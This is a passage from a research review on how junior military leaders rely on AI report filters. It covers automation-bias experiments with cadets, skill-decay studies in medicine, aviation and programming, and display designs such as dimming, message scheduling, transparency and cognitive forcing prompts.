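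The cadets may also simply have been reluctant to change their minds. They changed their answers little more than half as often as the public, and about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI. A general habit of sticking to a decision would produce that pattern even if the cadets had no special understanding of AI. The habit helped in this task, but it could hurt the lieutenant at the road junction if she has decided on the east and a correct report then points north.

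The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in training. The public barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the cadets were responding to a sentence about testing, which the supplier of a bad filter could also write. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as tested should have been no more accurate than the other.

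This also limits what the experiment shows about calibrated trust. Advice that is right half the time in a choice between two answers is no better than a coin toss. Participants didn't know that, and after the practice rounds they got no feedback that would have let them find out.

The groups differed in other ways too. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. Nobody tested the same cadets before and after a course on AI, or compared trained cadets with untrained ones, though either comparison would be much better evidence about training.

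The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result, because the experiment did not train anyone. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

For a platoon leader, the biggest difference is that the cadets studied the picture and committed to an answer before they saw the AI's input. A leader with a filter forms her view from the software's selection, so she has no earlier answer to defend. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much a filter would influence her.

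It also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The cadets were completing a survey that took about 12 minutes, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks. They weren't tired, in danger or leading a platoon. Most squad leaders are sergeants who never attended West Point, and the paper recommends repeating the work with noncommissioned officers.

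### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger study of about 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. People who know nothing about a technology may be wary of it, while beginners know enough to feel confident but don't yet see its limits. Psychologists call this overconfidence the Dunning-Kruger effect.

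The results roughly matched the curve the researchers had expected. People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The rise was steeper, from 19 to 29 per cent, for familiarity with AI alone, which the researchers measured by asking people how they had come across the subject.

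The curve counts every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn interpret its low end as algorithm aversion, its peak as automation bias and its high end as appropriate reliance, but telling these apart requires knowing which changes were improvements. If the best informed trusted the AI the right amount when they changed 16 per cent of their answers, a rate of 20 per cent can't be evidence that novices trusted it too little.

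In the paper, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice. Of their changes that either fixed or introduced an error, the share that fixed one rose with AI background from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people to judge advice, at least when they are unsure of themselves. However, very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both quiz questions about AI.

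A lieutenant who uses a chatbot at home and has seen one demonstration of a filter might be near the peak of the curve. If so, a short introduction could make her rely on the filter more without teaching her where it fails. This worry is reasonable, but the effect is only a few percentage points in a civilian sample, and the West Point analysis found no link between AI background and following wrong advice.

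### When soldiers can check with their own eyes

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. The trainees played gunners using a remote-controlled weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, that showed a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

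Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software. Across all 24 clips, wrong labels were as common as right ones. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly, even with lower-resolution video, where a right label should have helped most and a wrong one should have been most dangerous.

Before they began, the trainees had learned that the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that some may therefore have ignored the labels, or that people prefer to rely on what they see themselves. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Ignoring the labels made sense here because so many were wrong, but trainees who ignored a system that was nearly always right would lose useful help.

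The result applies best to a weapon sight or goggles, where software marks things that a soldier can also see. It applies poorly to the lieutenant's messages, because she can't see behind the wood to the north. If a filter drops the noise report, her preference for her own eyes won't protect her.

Older research studied aids that help soldiers find or identify targets. In experiments published in 2003 by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students used an automated aid to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. The same person can therefore go from too much trust to too little within a session. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, trust recovered, but it also rose when it was unwarranted.

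In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied a combat identification aid, which comes closer to the problem of a silent filter. Such an aid sends a signal to a target and reports a friend if a transponder answers. If nothing answers, it reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. Soldiers find it hard to judge how much to rely on an "unknown" report. Participants who were told how reliable the aid was relied on it more appropriately than those who weren't.

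The lieutenant's quiet screen is just as ambiguous, but the identification aid at least displays the word "unknown".

### What officers say about trust

Surveys can cover uses of AI that would be hard to stage in an experiment, but they record what people say they would trust, not what they do. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly a hundred gave usable answers, according to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's own summary of the results, published by the Modern War Institute. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features, including purpose, precision and how much control a human kept.

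On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. Trust fell most, to 0.47, when civilian casualties were heavy. Lushenko concludes that officers can be sceptical of AI. They did trust some systems more than others, but most of these averages are above 0.5, so mild trust describes their attitude better than distrust.

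Officers trusted AI for gathering intelligence more than AI for strikes, with an average of 0.68. They have good reason to worry more about a machine that fires missiles than one that handles reports. But they would probably extend the same trust to an AI filter, and a report it misses can also get people killed.

Junior leaders may be more trusting than these officers, most of whom were between 36 and 55. Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

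This is consistent with the West Point result, because people's opinions about an imaginary weapon poorly predict what they do with a real recommendation. A lieutenant who says in a survey that she trusts AI may still call the neighbouring platoon to check, and one who says she distrusts it may follow its recommendation when she has one minute to decide.

The survey also leaves out missed reports, the fault that matters most in a filter. Lushenko's measure of precision concerns false alarms, and one officer wanted it "above 95 percent" for strike systems that work without a human. None of the nine features described how often a system fails to report something that is there, so the officers could not say how many misses they would accept.

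## Does relying on a filter weaken a junior leader's own skill?

Relying on a filter could weaken a junior leader's skill, and for a new lieutenant the most likely problem is never acquiring it. The best evidence for this comes from programmers, who learned less about a new tool when an AI helped them use it. The evidence that experts lose a skill they already have is weaker. One study of Polish doctors found a decline, but a later Norwegian trial did not. None of the studies below measured skill loss in squad, platoon or company leaders using an AI filter, so everything here about lieutenants is inferred from other groups.

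Failing to learn a skill is different from deskilling, in which an existing skill decays. A platoon sergeant who sorted reports for ten years and then left the job to software might lose some of that skill. A leader may also keep her skill but make less effort while the aid is on.

Taking the filter away would help tell these cases apart. A leader who has only been making less effort should recover quickly. One whose skill has decayed needs practice, and one who never learned the skill needs teaching from the beginning.

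Decay is mainly a risk for sergeants and captains who learned their trade before filters arrived, while reduced effort can affect anyone.

### What a leader learns from raw reports

In the 1980s Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders to find out how they chose between options under time pressure, and found that they mostly didn't compare options. An experienced commander recognised a situation as a familiar type from a few cues. He then knew what to expect, what to watch for and what usually works. He imagined carrying out the obvious action and changed it if he could see it going wrong.

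In Klein's best-known example, a fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, the living room was too hot, and everything was oddly quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. He could tell something was wrong because he had seen many ordinary kitchen fires.

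The platoon leader at the road junction needs the same kind of background. She won't recognize that a report of an engine behind a wood is unusual unless she knows what reports from that flank usually contain, and she learns that by reading many routine ones.

The earlier worked example shows how much of this background she could lose. Her platoon gets 100 reports a day, one of them important, and the filter lets through 95 per cent of important reports and 2 per cent of the others. In a ten-day exercise without the filter, she would see 10 important reports and 990 unimportant ones. With it, she would see nine or ten important reports and about 20 unimportant ones.

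A junior leader who relies on the filter would still learn most of how to recognize an important report, but very little about what normal traffic looks like. She would also come to expect about one report in three to matter, when the true figure is one in a hundred. If the filter failed during a fight, she might mistake ordinary reports for emergencies.

Raw reports don't teach much by themselves, so this loss is easy to exaggerate. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and where they get plenty of practice with timely feedback. A lieutenant who reads about an engine and never finds out what it was learns almost nothing. She also has a platoon to run and can't read all 100 reports. Without an AI filter, she would learn from whatever her sergeant passed on, although he could tell her why he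 thought it mattered.

### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The best-known evidence that skill decays comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp. Doctors judge their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This share is called the adenoma detection rate.

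Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before with those done without AI in the three months after, when the centres were using it for other patients. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648 (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

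That is a relative fall of about a fifth in three months, among experienced people. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be slight or very serious.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Zhou worries mainly that the two groups of patients may have differed, and in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against blaming AI alone. But one known difference strengthens the finding. The share of women fell from 62 to 55 per cent, and men are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have had slightly more to find in the later period.

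Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which is a more awkward gap. Doctors who had started to hurry would find fewer adenomas even if they could still recognise them as well as before. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, which suggests that the doctors mainly missed less advanced growths. That shouldn't reassure a lieutenant much, since a faint cue may be the only warning she gets.

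*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that separates a lasting loss of skill from a passing effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

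| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% (AI still in use for other patients) |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. They returned to their original level afterwards, in results adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed throughout. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, it was closer to reduced effort, or a habit of waiting for the AI's box, than to a lost skill.

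Even a temporary loss of skill could be fatal to a platoon. A lieutenant whose filter cuts out halfway through a battle is like the Polish doctors, who had AI for some patients and not for others. The lieutenant would not have the long run of examinations over which the Norwegians could readjust to working without it.

The Norwegian trial is also less reassuring than its headline result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of those six doctors got worse and three got better. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations after the AI was removed, one only 14. No group of trainees worked without AI throughout, so we don't know whether the trainees would have improved without it.

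Concern about skill loss is much more common than evidence of it. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such loss only in the Polish study.

If the Polish effect is real, it also makes the benefit of such aids harder to measure. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Budzyń and colleagues asked whether part of that gap might come from doctors getting worse at unaided examinations. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking each trial's design. An army could run into the same problem if it tested a filter by having the same leaders work with it one day and without it the next.

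### Pilots who could fly but lost track of where they were

People in aviation have worried about skill decay for longer than people in medicine have. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails.

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 by having airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still mostly scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

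This is probably the closest parallel to a sergeant or captain who stops sorting reports. Such a leader risks losing the ability to keep a picture of the situation in mind, which is the kind of skill the pilots struggled with. The link with mind-wandering also suggests that a leader who keeps thinking about the reports while the filter sorts them could retain more of that skill. But Casner's team tested the pilots at only one point in their careers. Without a test from before they began using automation, it is hard to tell how much skill they had lost and how much they had never had.

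The same doubt applies to aviation's most famous example, Air France flight 447, which stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after a faulty airspeed reading caused the automatic system to hand control back to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of skill degradation. Yet the accident report it quotes lists "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" as a contributing cause. The crew had never been taught this skill, so keeping up their existing skills might not have prevented the accident.

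Researchers haven't settled this question, but regulators have already acted. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration tells operators to maintain their pilots' manual skills and to have them keep checking whether the automation's output is reasonable.

Satellite navigation is a familiar example of the problem. In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk unfamiliar routes in a Japanese city. Those who used a satellite navigation device walked farther and stopped more often than those with paper maps. The device users also drew less accurate sketch maps afterwards than people who had first walked the route with a guide. This was a failure to learn about the place, and the devices were much cruder than a modern phone.

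In the better-known study of skill decay, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers with more experience of satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested a few of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime. But the drivers chose how much to use it, and so few came back for the second test that its result is only suggestive.

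Both studies concern finding a route, a much narrower task than understanding an enemy. But a lieutenant who follows a filter's alerts one by one could likewise succeed in an exercise without being able to draw a map of what happened.

### Programmers who finished the task and learned less

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports the most useful experiment for a new lieutenant, because it randomly assigned AI help with an unfamiliar task. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used before, and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

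The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives the difference as 17 per cent). The AI did not save significant time on average, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to notice an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers who used AI ran into fewer errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three and had to work out what had caused them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. A lieutenant makes a similar error when she dismisses a report that turns out to matter. If a filter dismisses the report for her, she loses the chance to learn from the mistake.

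The risk extends beyond beginners. Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the study, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, those who worked without AI scored higher on average. A captain who knows her job well may face the same risk when she meets a new enemy, because she too has something to learn and a filter could keep her from learning it.

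Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the AI. Groups that had it write or repair their code averaged 24 to 39 per cent, while groups that asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged 65 to 86 per cent. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took an average of 22 minutes, barely longer than the 19.5 minutes for those who handed the whole task to the AI. But each group had only two to seven members, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may simply reflect that good learners ask better questions.

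The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it can't show what anyone would remember a month later or learn over a year. Answering questions about a Python library is also very different from judging a battlefield. But Shen and Tamkin expect worse effects from software that needs less human involvement than a chat assistant, and a filter needs hardly any. The programmers had to ask for help, whereas the lieutenant's reports would arrive already sorted.

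*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. People asked more often when asking cost less, and those who had asked did worse once the help was gone. They may have been struggling already, which would explain some of the gap. But if a lower cost encourages people to rely on help, a filter that is always on could encourage it even more, because leaders get its help without asking.

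Longer-term evidence is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they were on the rosters of elite contests. This is probably because those contests ban AI, so the people who qualify have used it to practise rather than to avoid practising. The researchers inferred AI use from people's records and didn't control who used it. Still, the result suggests that the same filter could slow one lieutenant's learning without harming another's.

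Armies could easily miss a decline in leaders' own skill, because they will have plenty of data on how leaders perform with the software and little on what they can do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same problem in civilian work. Usage records cover very large numbers of people but mainly capture skills they already have, while experiments that measure learning are small. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

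Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's centre for leadership at Fort Leavenworth, is more worried. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he predicts that unless the Army counters dependence on AI, essential competencies "will atrophy in the next generation of leaders". This is an argument based on preliminary studies from education and cognitive science. It also doesn't distinguish losing skills from never learning them, and leaders who grow up with filters may never learn them. But he is right that the Army has to gather its own evidence in realistic exercises, because civilian studies can't reproduce exhaustion, danger and broken communications.

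### What a leader might gain in exchange

Defenders of filtering can reply that spending less time sorting reports frees a leader for more important work. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that "in a perfect world" AI could let people hand over technical detail and concentrate on higher-level choices. Colonel Bell's battalions at Fort Polk did use the time they gained to rehearse. But neither Kahn nor Bell measured whether anyone's judgment improved, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers didn't save much time. A lieutenant who uses ten spare minutes to ask her squad leaders in person what they have heard is still practising the skill, but she loses that practice if her company commander fills the time with another task.

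Some skills are worth giving up. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than he can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn quotes the Navy's flight manual, which tells the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching closely.

The launch suits automation because it is brief and nearly the same every time, and the computer can sense what it needs. Adding up a platoon's ammunition shares some of these features, and few people would mind if a lieutenant lost her skill at arithmetic. Recognising that a report from the north is strange shares none of them, because the enemy is trying to make each occasion different and the filter may have no sensor behind the wood. The lieutenant is also most likely to need this skill suddenly, when jamming has cut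 her off from the software.

Training with a good aid may even improve a person's own skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. With only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. Doctors who were already finding many adenomas learned faster, while those finding few didn't change. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, but the pattern resembles the one among competitive programmers, where the strongest lost nothing.

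Colonoscopy software makes it easier for doctors to learn from its output than many filters would. When it draws a box, the doctor sees both the growth and the healthy tissue around it, and can decide at once whether the software is right. A lieutenant whose filter orders or highlights her reports can learn in a similar way, by comparing the report it ranked first with the one it ranked thirty-first and finding out later which mattered. She can't make that comparison if the filter withholds reports.

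## Which displays and controls keep the leader's picture accurate?

The evidence favors dimming unimportant items over removing them, because dimming saves a leader time and leaves everything where she can check it. Explanations and prompts can help her reject a machine's wrong advice, though neither does so reliably. The lieutenant at the road junction most needs controls that might lead her to a withheld report, but most of these are still only proposals.

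### Dimming and removing

In *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) tested an algorithm that rated every aircraft in a crowded simulated airspace by threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The 27 participants, all experienced US Navy users, monitored the airspace and took defensive action against serious threats.

Dimming made responses to threatening aircraft 25 per cent timelier, with an especially large benefit for threats away from the centre of the display. The users still relied on their own judgment. They didn't fully trust the ratings and spot-checked them, and they judged almost the same aircraft to be threatening with the dimming as without it. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the dimmed display.

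The Illinois scouts did much worse with their aid, missing nuclear devices when an arrow pointed at a tank, possibly because an arrow picks out a single spot, while dimming leaves several bright symbols to search and the rest faintly visible. The Navy users also had experience of the job. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered more.

Dimming protects against errors of omission only if the user can still see the dimmed item. A grey symbol that is visible on a large console indoors may vanish on a phone in sunlight, and it is then hidden even though nobody chose to hide it. Dimming also works better on a map than in a list, because a map takes up the same space however many symbols are faint, while grey messages take as much scrolling as black ones.

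Restoring items removed from a display takes time. In 2001 Yeh and Wickens compared colour, brightness and removal on electronic battlefield maps that showed several classes of information. Colour and brightness helped people concentrate on one class while the others stayed on the map. When people could remove and restore classes, the time this took largely cancelled the benefit of a less cluttered map. They knew what they had removed, but a leader whose filter withholds items would not know what was missing.

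Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) point out in *GiCoMAF* that most command maps let users hide information only in whole layers. If the lieutenant hides the layer of reports from neighbouring units to remove their supply traffic, the report of engine noise disappears too. Zak and colleagues designed a filter that decides separately whether to show each item. To train it, they had 13 professional drone operators support a battalion in a simulated attack on an urban neighbourhood. During pauses in the simulation, the operators rated the items on their map from very important to distracting and drew the areas that interested them.

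The filter may hide an item of neutral importance inside the operator's area of interest, where clutter does the most harm. It can leave the same kind of item visible outside that area in case the mission moves that way. For a lieutenant watching the east, the filter would hide a routine report from the east but leave a similar one from the north on the map.

But the operators rated what they thought was important during the mission, before they knew how it would end. A model that closely matches their ratings has learned their opinions, including any blind spots they share. Zak and colleagues also warn that automatic filtering can reduce awareness of whatever it hides. Their paper describes how they built the filter but does not report a trial of its effect on awareness.

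### Delaying and reminding

A filter can also hold a message until the leader has time for it. In the early 2000s Honeywell Laboratories built a Communications Scheduler for soldiers on foot, as part of the Army's Future Force Warrior programme. *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that uses brain and heart sensors to estimate how much more information a soldier can take in, and schedules messages accordingly. Dylan Schmorrow, a Navy officer who led the wider research effort, explained in Avionics' *Q&A* (2005) that when a soldier was busy, the computer held back medium- and low-priority messages but still sent high-priority ones.

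The results were mixed. In an early Honeywell experiment, people with the scheduler had better situational awareness and understood more of their messages under high workload. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) reports a later outdoor test in which overloaded users did better on their main task when the system managed interruptions, but were less aware of secondary tasks. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the system correctly identifies which interruptions can wait.

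Delaying a message is safer than deleting it because the message still arrives, but it may arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a vehicle will reach the junction from the north in 20 minutes, a Javelin team needs 12 minutes to move, and the lieutenant needs one minute to decide. The scheduler can then hold the report of the vehicle's noise for at most seven minutes. Its sensors could estimate how busy she is, but not how long her missile team takes to move. A fixed limit on how long any message can wait would be crude, but better than holding messages until she is calm, which could take an hour in a fight.

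The scheduler can therefore keep the leader from missing an urgent message among trivial ones, but it can also cause an error of omission by giving low priority to a message that turns out to be urgent. A withholding filter makes the same ranking mistake, but with the scheduler the leader eventually finds out.

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tried almost the reverse and reminded people of what they had missed. An eye-tracker followed the gaze of 25 students, most with some military training, as each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy. When a drone was lost or the convoy entered a missile's range, the system showed a message, a colour change or a flashing box if the student didn't look at the right part of the display within three seconds. This directly addresses errors of omission without adding anything to the screen of someone who looks in time.

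Students scored higher with the reminders overall, but the gain appeared only among those who did the mission without them first. Jei and colleagues suggest that the reminders may help most once people know the task. A simpler possibility is that the reminders helped both groups, but practice hid the benefit in the group that had them first. Students who got the reminders on their second run benefited from both the reminders and practice. Those who got them on their first run had the benefit of practice only on the run without reminders, so if the two benefits were about equal, their scores would be about the same on both runs.

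The reminders didn't significantly change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption. Most students also said they hadn't noticed the cues, which is surprising because the cues were flashing boxes, and this leaves some doubt about how the aid worked. The room had three 70-inch displays, but a phone is too small for gaze to reveal much about which message someone has read.

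A simpler version for a phone could list what has changed since the leader last looked. In a simplified naval task, undergraduates recovered poorly from interruptions with conventional displays and did significantly better when software detected the changes and showed them again. A lieutenant who looks up after ten minutes of moving squads has the same problem. Neither kind of reminder can help with a report the filter removed, because the software has already classed it as unneeded.

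### Explaining the machine

The Army Research Laboratory's situation awareness-based agent transparency model describes what software should show its user. Jessie Chen and colleagues built it on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the software shows its current actions and goals. The second level adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and level of uncertainty.

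At the junction, the first level might read "possible vehicle east, recommend both Javelin teams there". The second would add that the drone detected a heat signature and that the east road is the fastest approach. The third would add an arrival time and a warning that no sensor covers the north.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people who directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software offered a first-choice plan and an alternative. Its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the software disclosed more, people made better decisions without taking longer or reporting more workload. They also trusted the software more, which is not in itself a benefit when it is wrong so often.

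This is good evidence that explanations can prevent errors of commission. It is weaker evidence about errors of omission, because the participants already had the information they needed to catch the mistake. For a withheld report, the most useful line in the explanation is probably the third-level warning about the north, which shows the lieutenant where the software lacks information without having to identify what is there.

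More explanation doesn't always help. Julia Wright and colleagues, also at the Army Research Laboratory, had people guide a convoy while software suggested route changes. When the software showed the reasons for its suggestions, people were less inclined to accept the suggestions without thinking. When it also showed how old the underlying information was, much of that benefit disappeared. The researchers thought the extra detail made the situation more ambiguous, which led people to defer to the software. In a second experiment, where people had fuller information about their surroundings, showing the reasons made little difference.

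The display should show a platoon leader how old a report is, but a bare "8 min" leaves her to work out how far a vehicle could have moved since then. At 15 kilometres an hour it could have gone two kilometres, and the display could show this by drawing a ring with a two-kilometre radius around the original position. This remedy is a guess, and somebody should test it before relying on it, because a map full of rings would be cluttered.

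An explanation also has to be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. If a recommendation to watch the east comes with the drone's picture, the leader can see at a glance whether the shape is a vehicle or a cow. To check "northern approach unlikely", she has to call the neighbouring platoon, which takes just as long with the explanation as without it.

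*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that command systems should make uncertainty visible and preserve human judgment. Pfaff imagines a model that flags a group of armoured vehicles as oddly spread out. Soldiers at the operations centre suspect either a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable, such as air defences, and look for signals that would tell them which. Keeping both explanations open is a good habit, and a display could support it by showing both. However, Pfaff offers a framework, not an experiment, and the soldiers in his example can stop to think in an operations centre, which a junior leader may not be able to do.

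Showing uncertainty as a percentage may do little, since a confidence figure was among the designs that did worse in the experiment on forced judgment described next.

### Making the leader judge first

A cognitive forcing function is a prompt that makes a person think before accepting a machine's answer. Medicine has long used such prompts, including checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) divided 199 online participants among three versions of these prompts and three comparison conditions. Participants had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour.

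In the first version, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they decided on their own, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The last group had no AI.

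People followed wrong suggestions less often when they were forced to think than when the suggestions were simply explained, but they still followed some. Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, a habit that a prompt to think interrupts. An explanation can improve that impression even when its content is wrong.

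People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, the opposite of how Navy users reacted to dimming. An army that chooses software by asking soldiers what they like would probably drop the prompts. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but an army would have to issue the software to all its platoon leaders, including those who don't.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a test in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which such prompts may have made automation bias worse, and links them to alert fatigue among physicians. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption can also add to mental load and lower performance.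 A tired lieutenant who sees a prompt forty times a day will learn to dismiss it without reading it.

The objection about time is also serious. If the leader has a minute to read her screen, a 30-second wait takes half of it. Twelve recommendations in an hour would add up to six minutes of waiting. Gains measured in a task about lunch don't justify this delay under fire.

Making the lieutenant judge first guards against errors of commission but does little to prevent errors of omission. If the filter has left out the noise report, her own view will also point east, and she may be more confident than if she had never been asked, because she will feel that she checked.

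The prompt is more useful earlier, while the platoon is digging in and a minute's delay matters little. The software could ask the leader where she expects the enemy and what report would change her mind. She might answer "east" and "any tracked engine from another direction". She would then have an expectation that later silence or noise could contradict, and the filter would have something to look for. None of these experiments tested this, but it avoids the worst of the delay, and a prompt meant to counter wrong advice might then help guard against missing information.

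### Controls over the filter itself

| Control | What it would do at the junction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the leader sets | Show any report of a tracked engine | Rules for whole map layers already exist, and Zak and colleagues criticise them as too coarse |
| Report types that always pass | Show every enemy report that comes from a person | Partly tested, since Honeywell's scheduler always sent high-priority messages |
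| Count of withheld items, with one-step access | Show how many reports the filter withheld, by subject | Proposed |
| Source of each report | Show that a neighbour heard the engine and did not see it | Proposed |
| Age of each report | Show when the neighbour heard it | Tested by Julia Wright's team, where it reduced the benefit of explanations |
| Time of last contact, and ground nobody is watching | Show that no sensor covers the north | Proposed |

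All of these measures are meant to reduce errors of omission. The experiments above provide little evidence on whether these measures work, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic and on how the filter fails.

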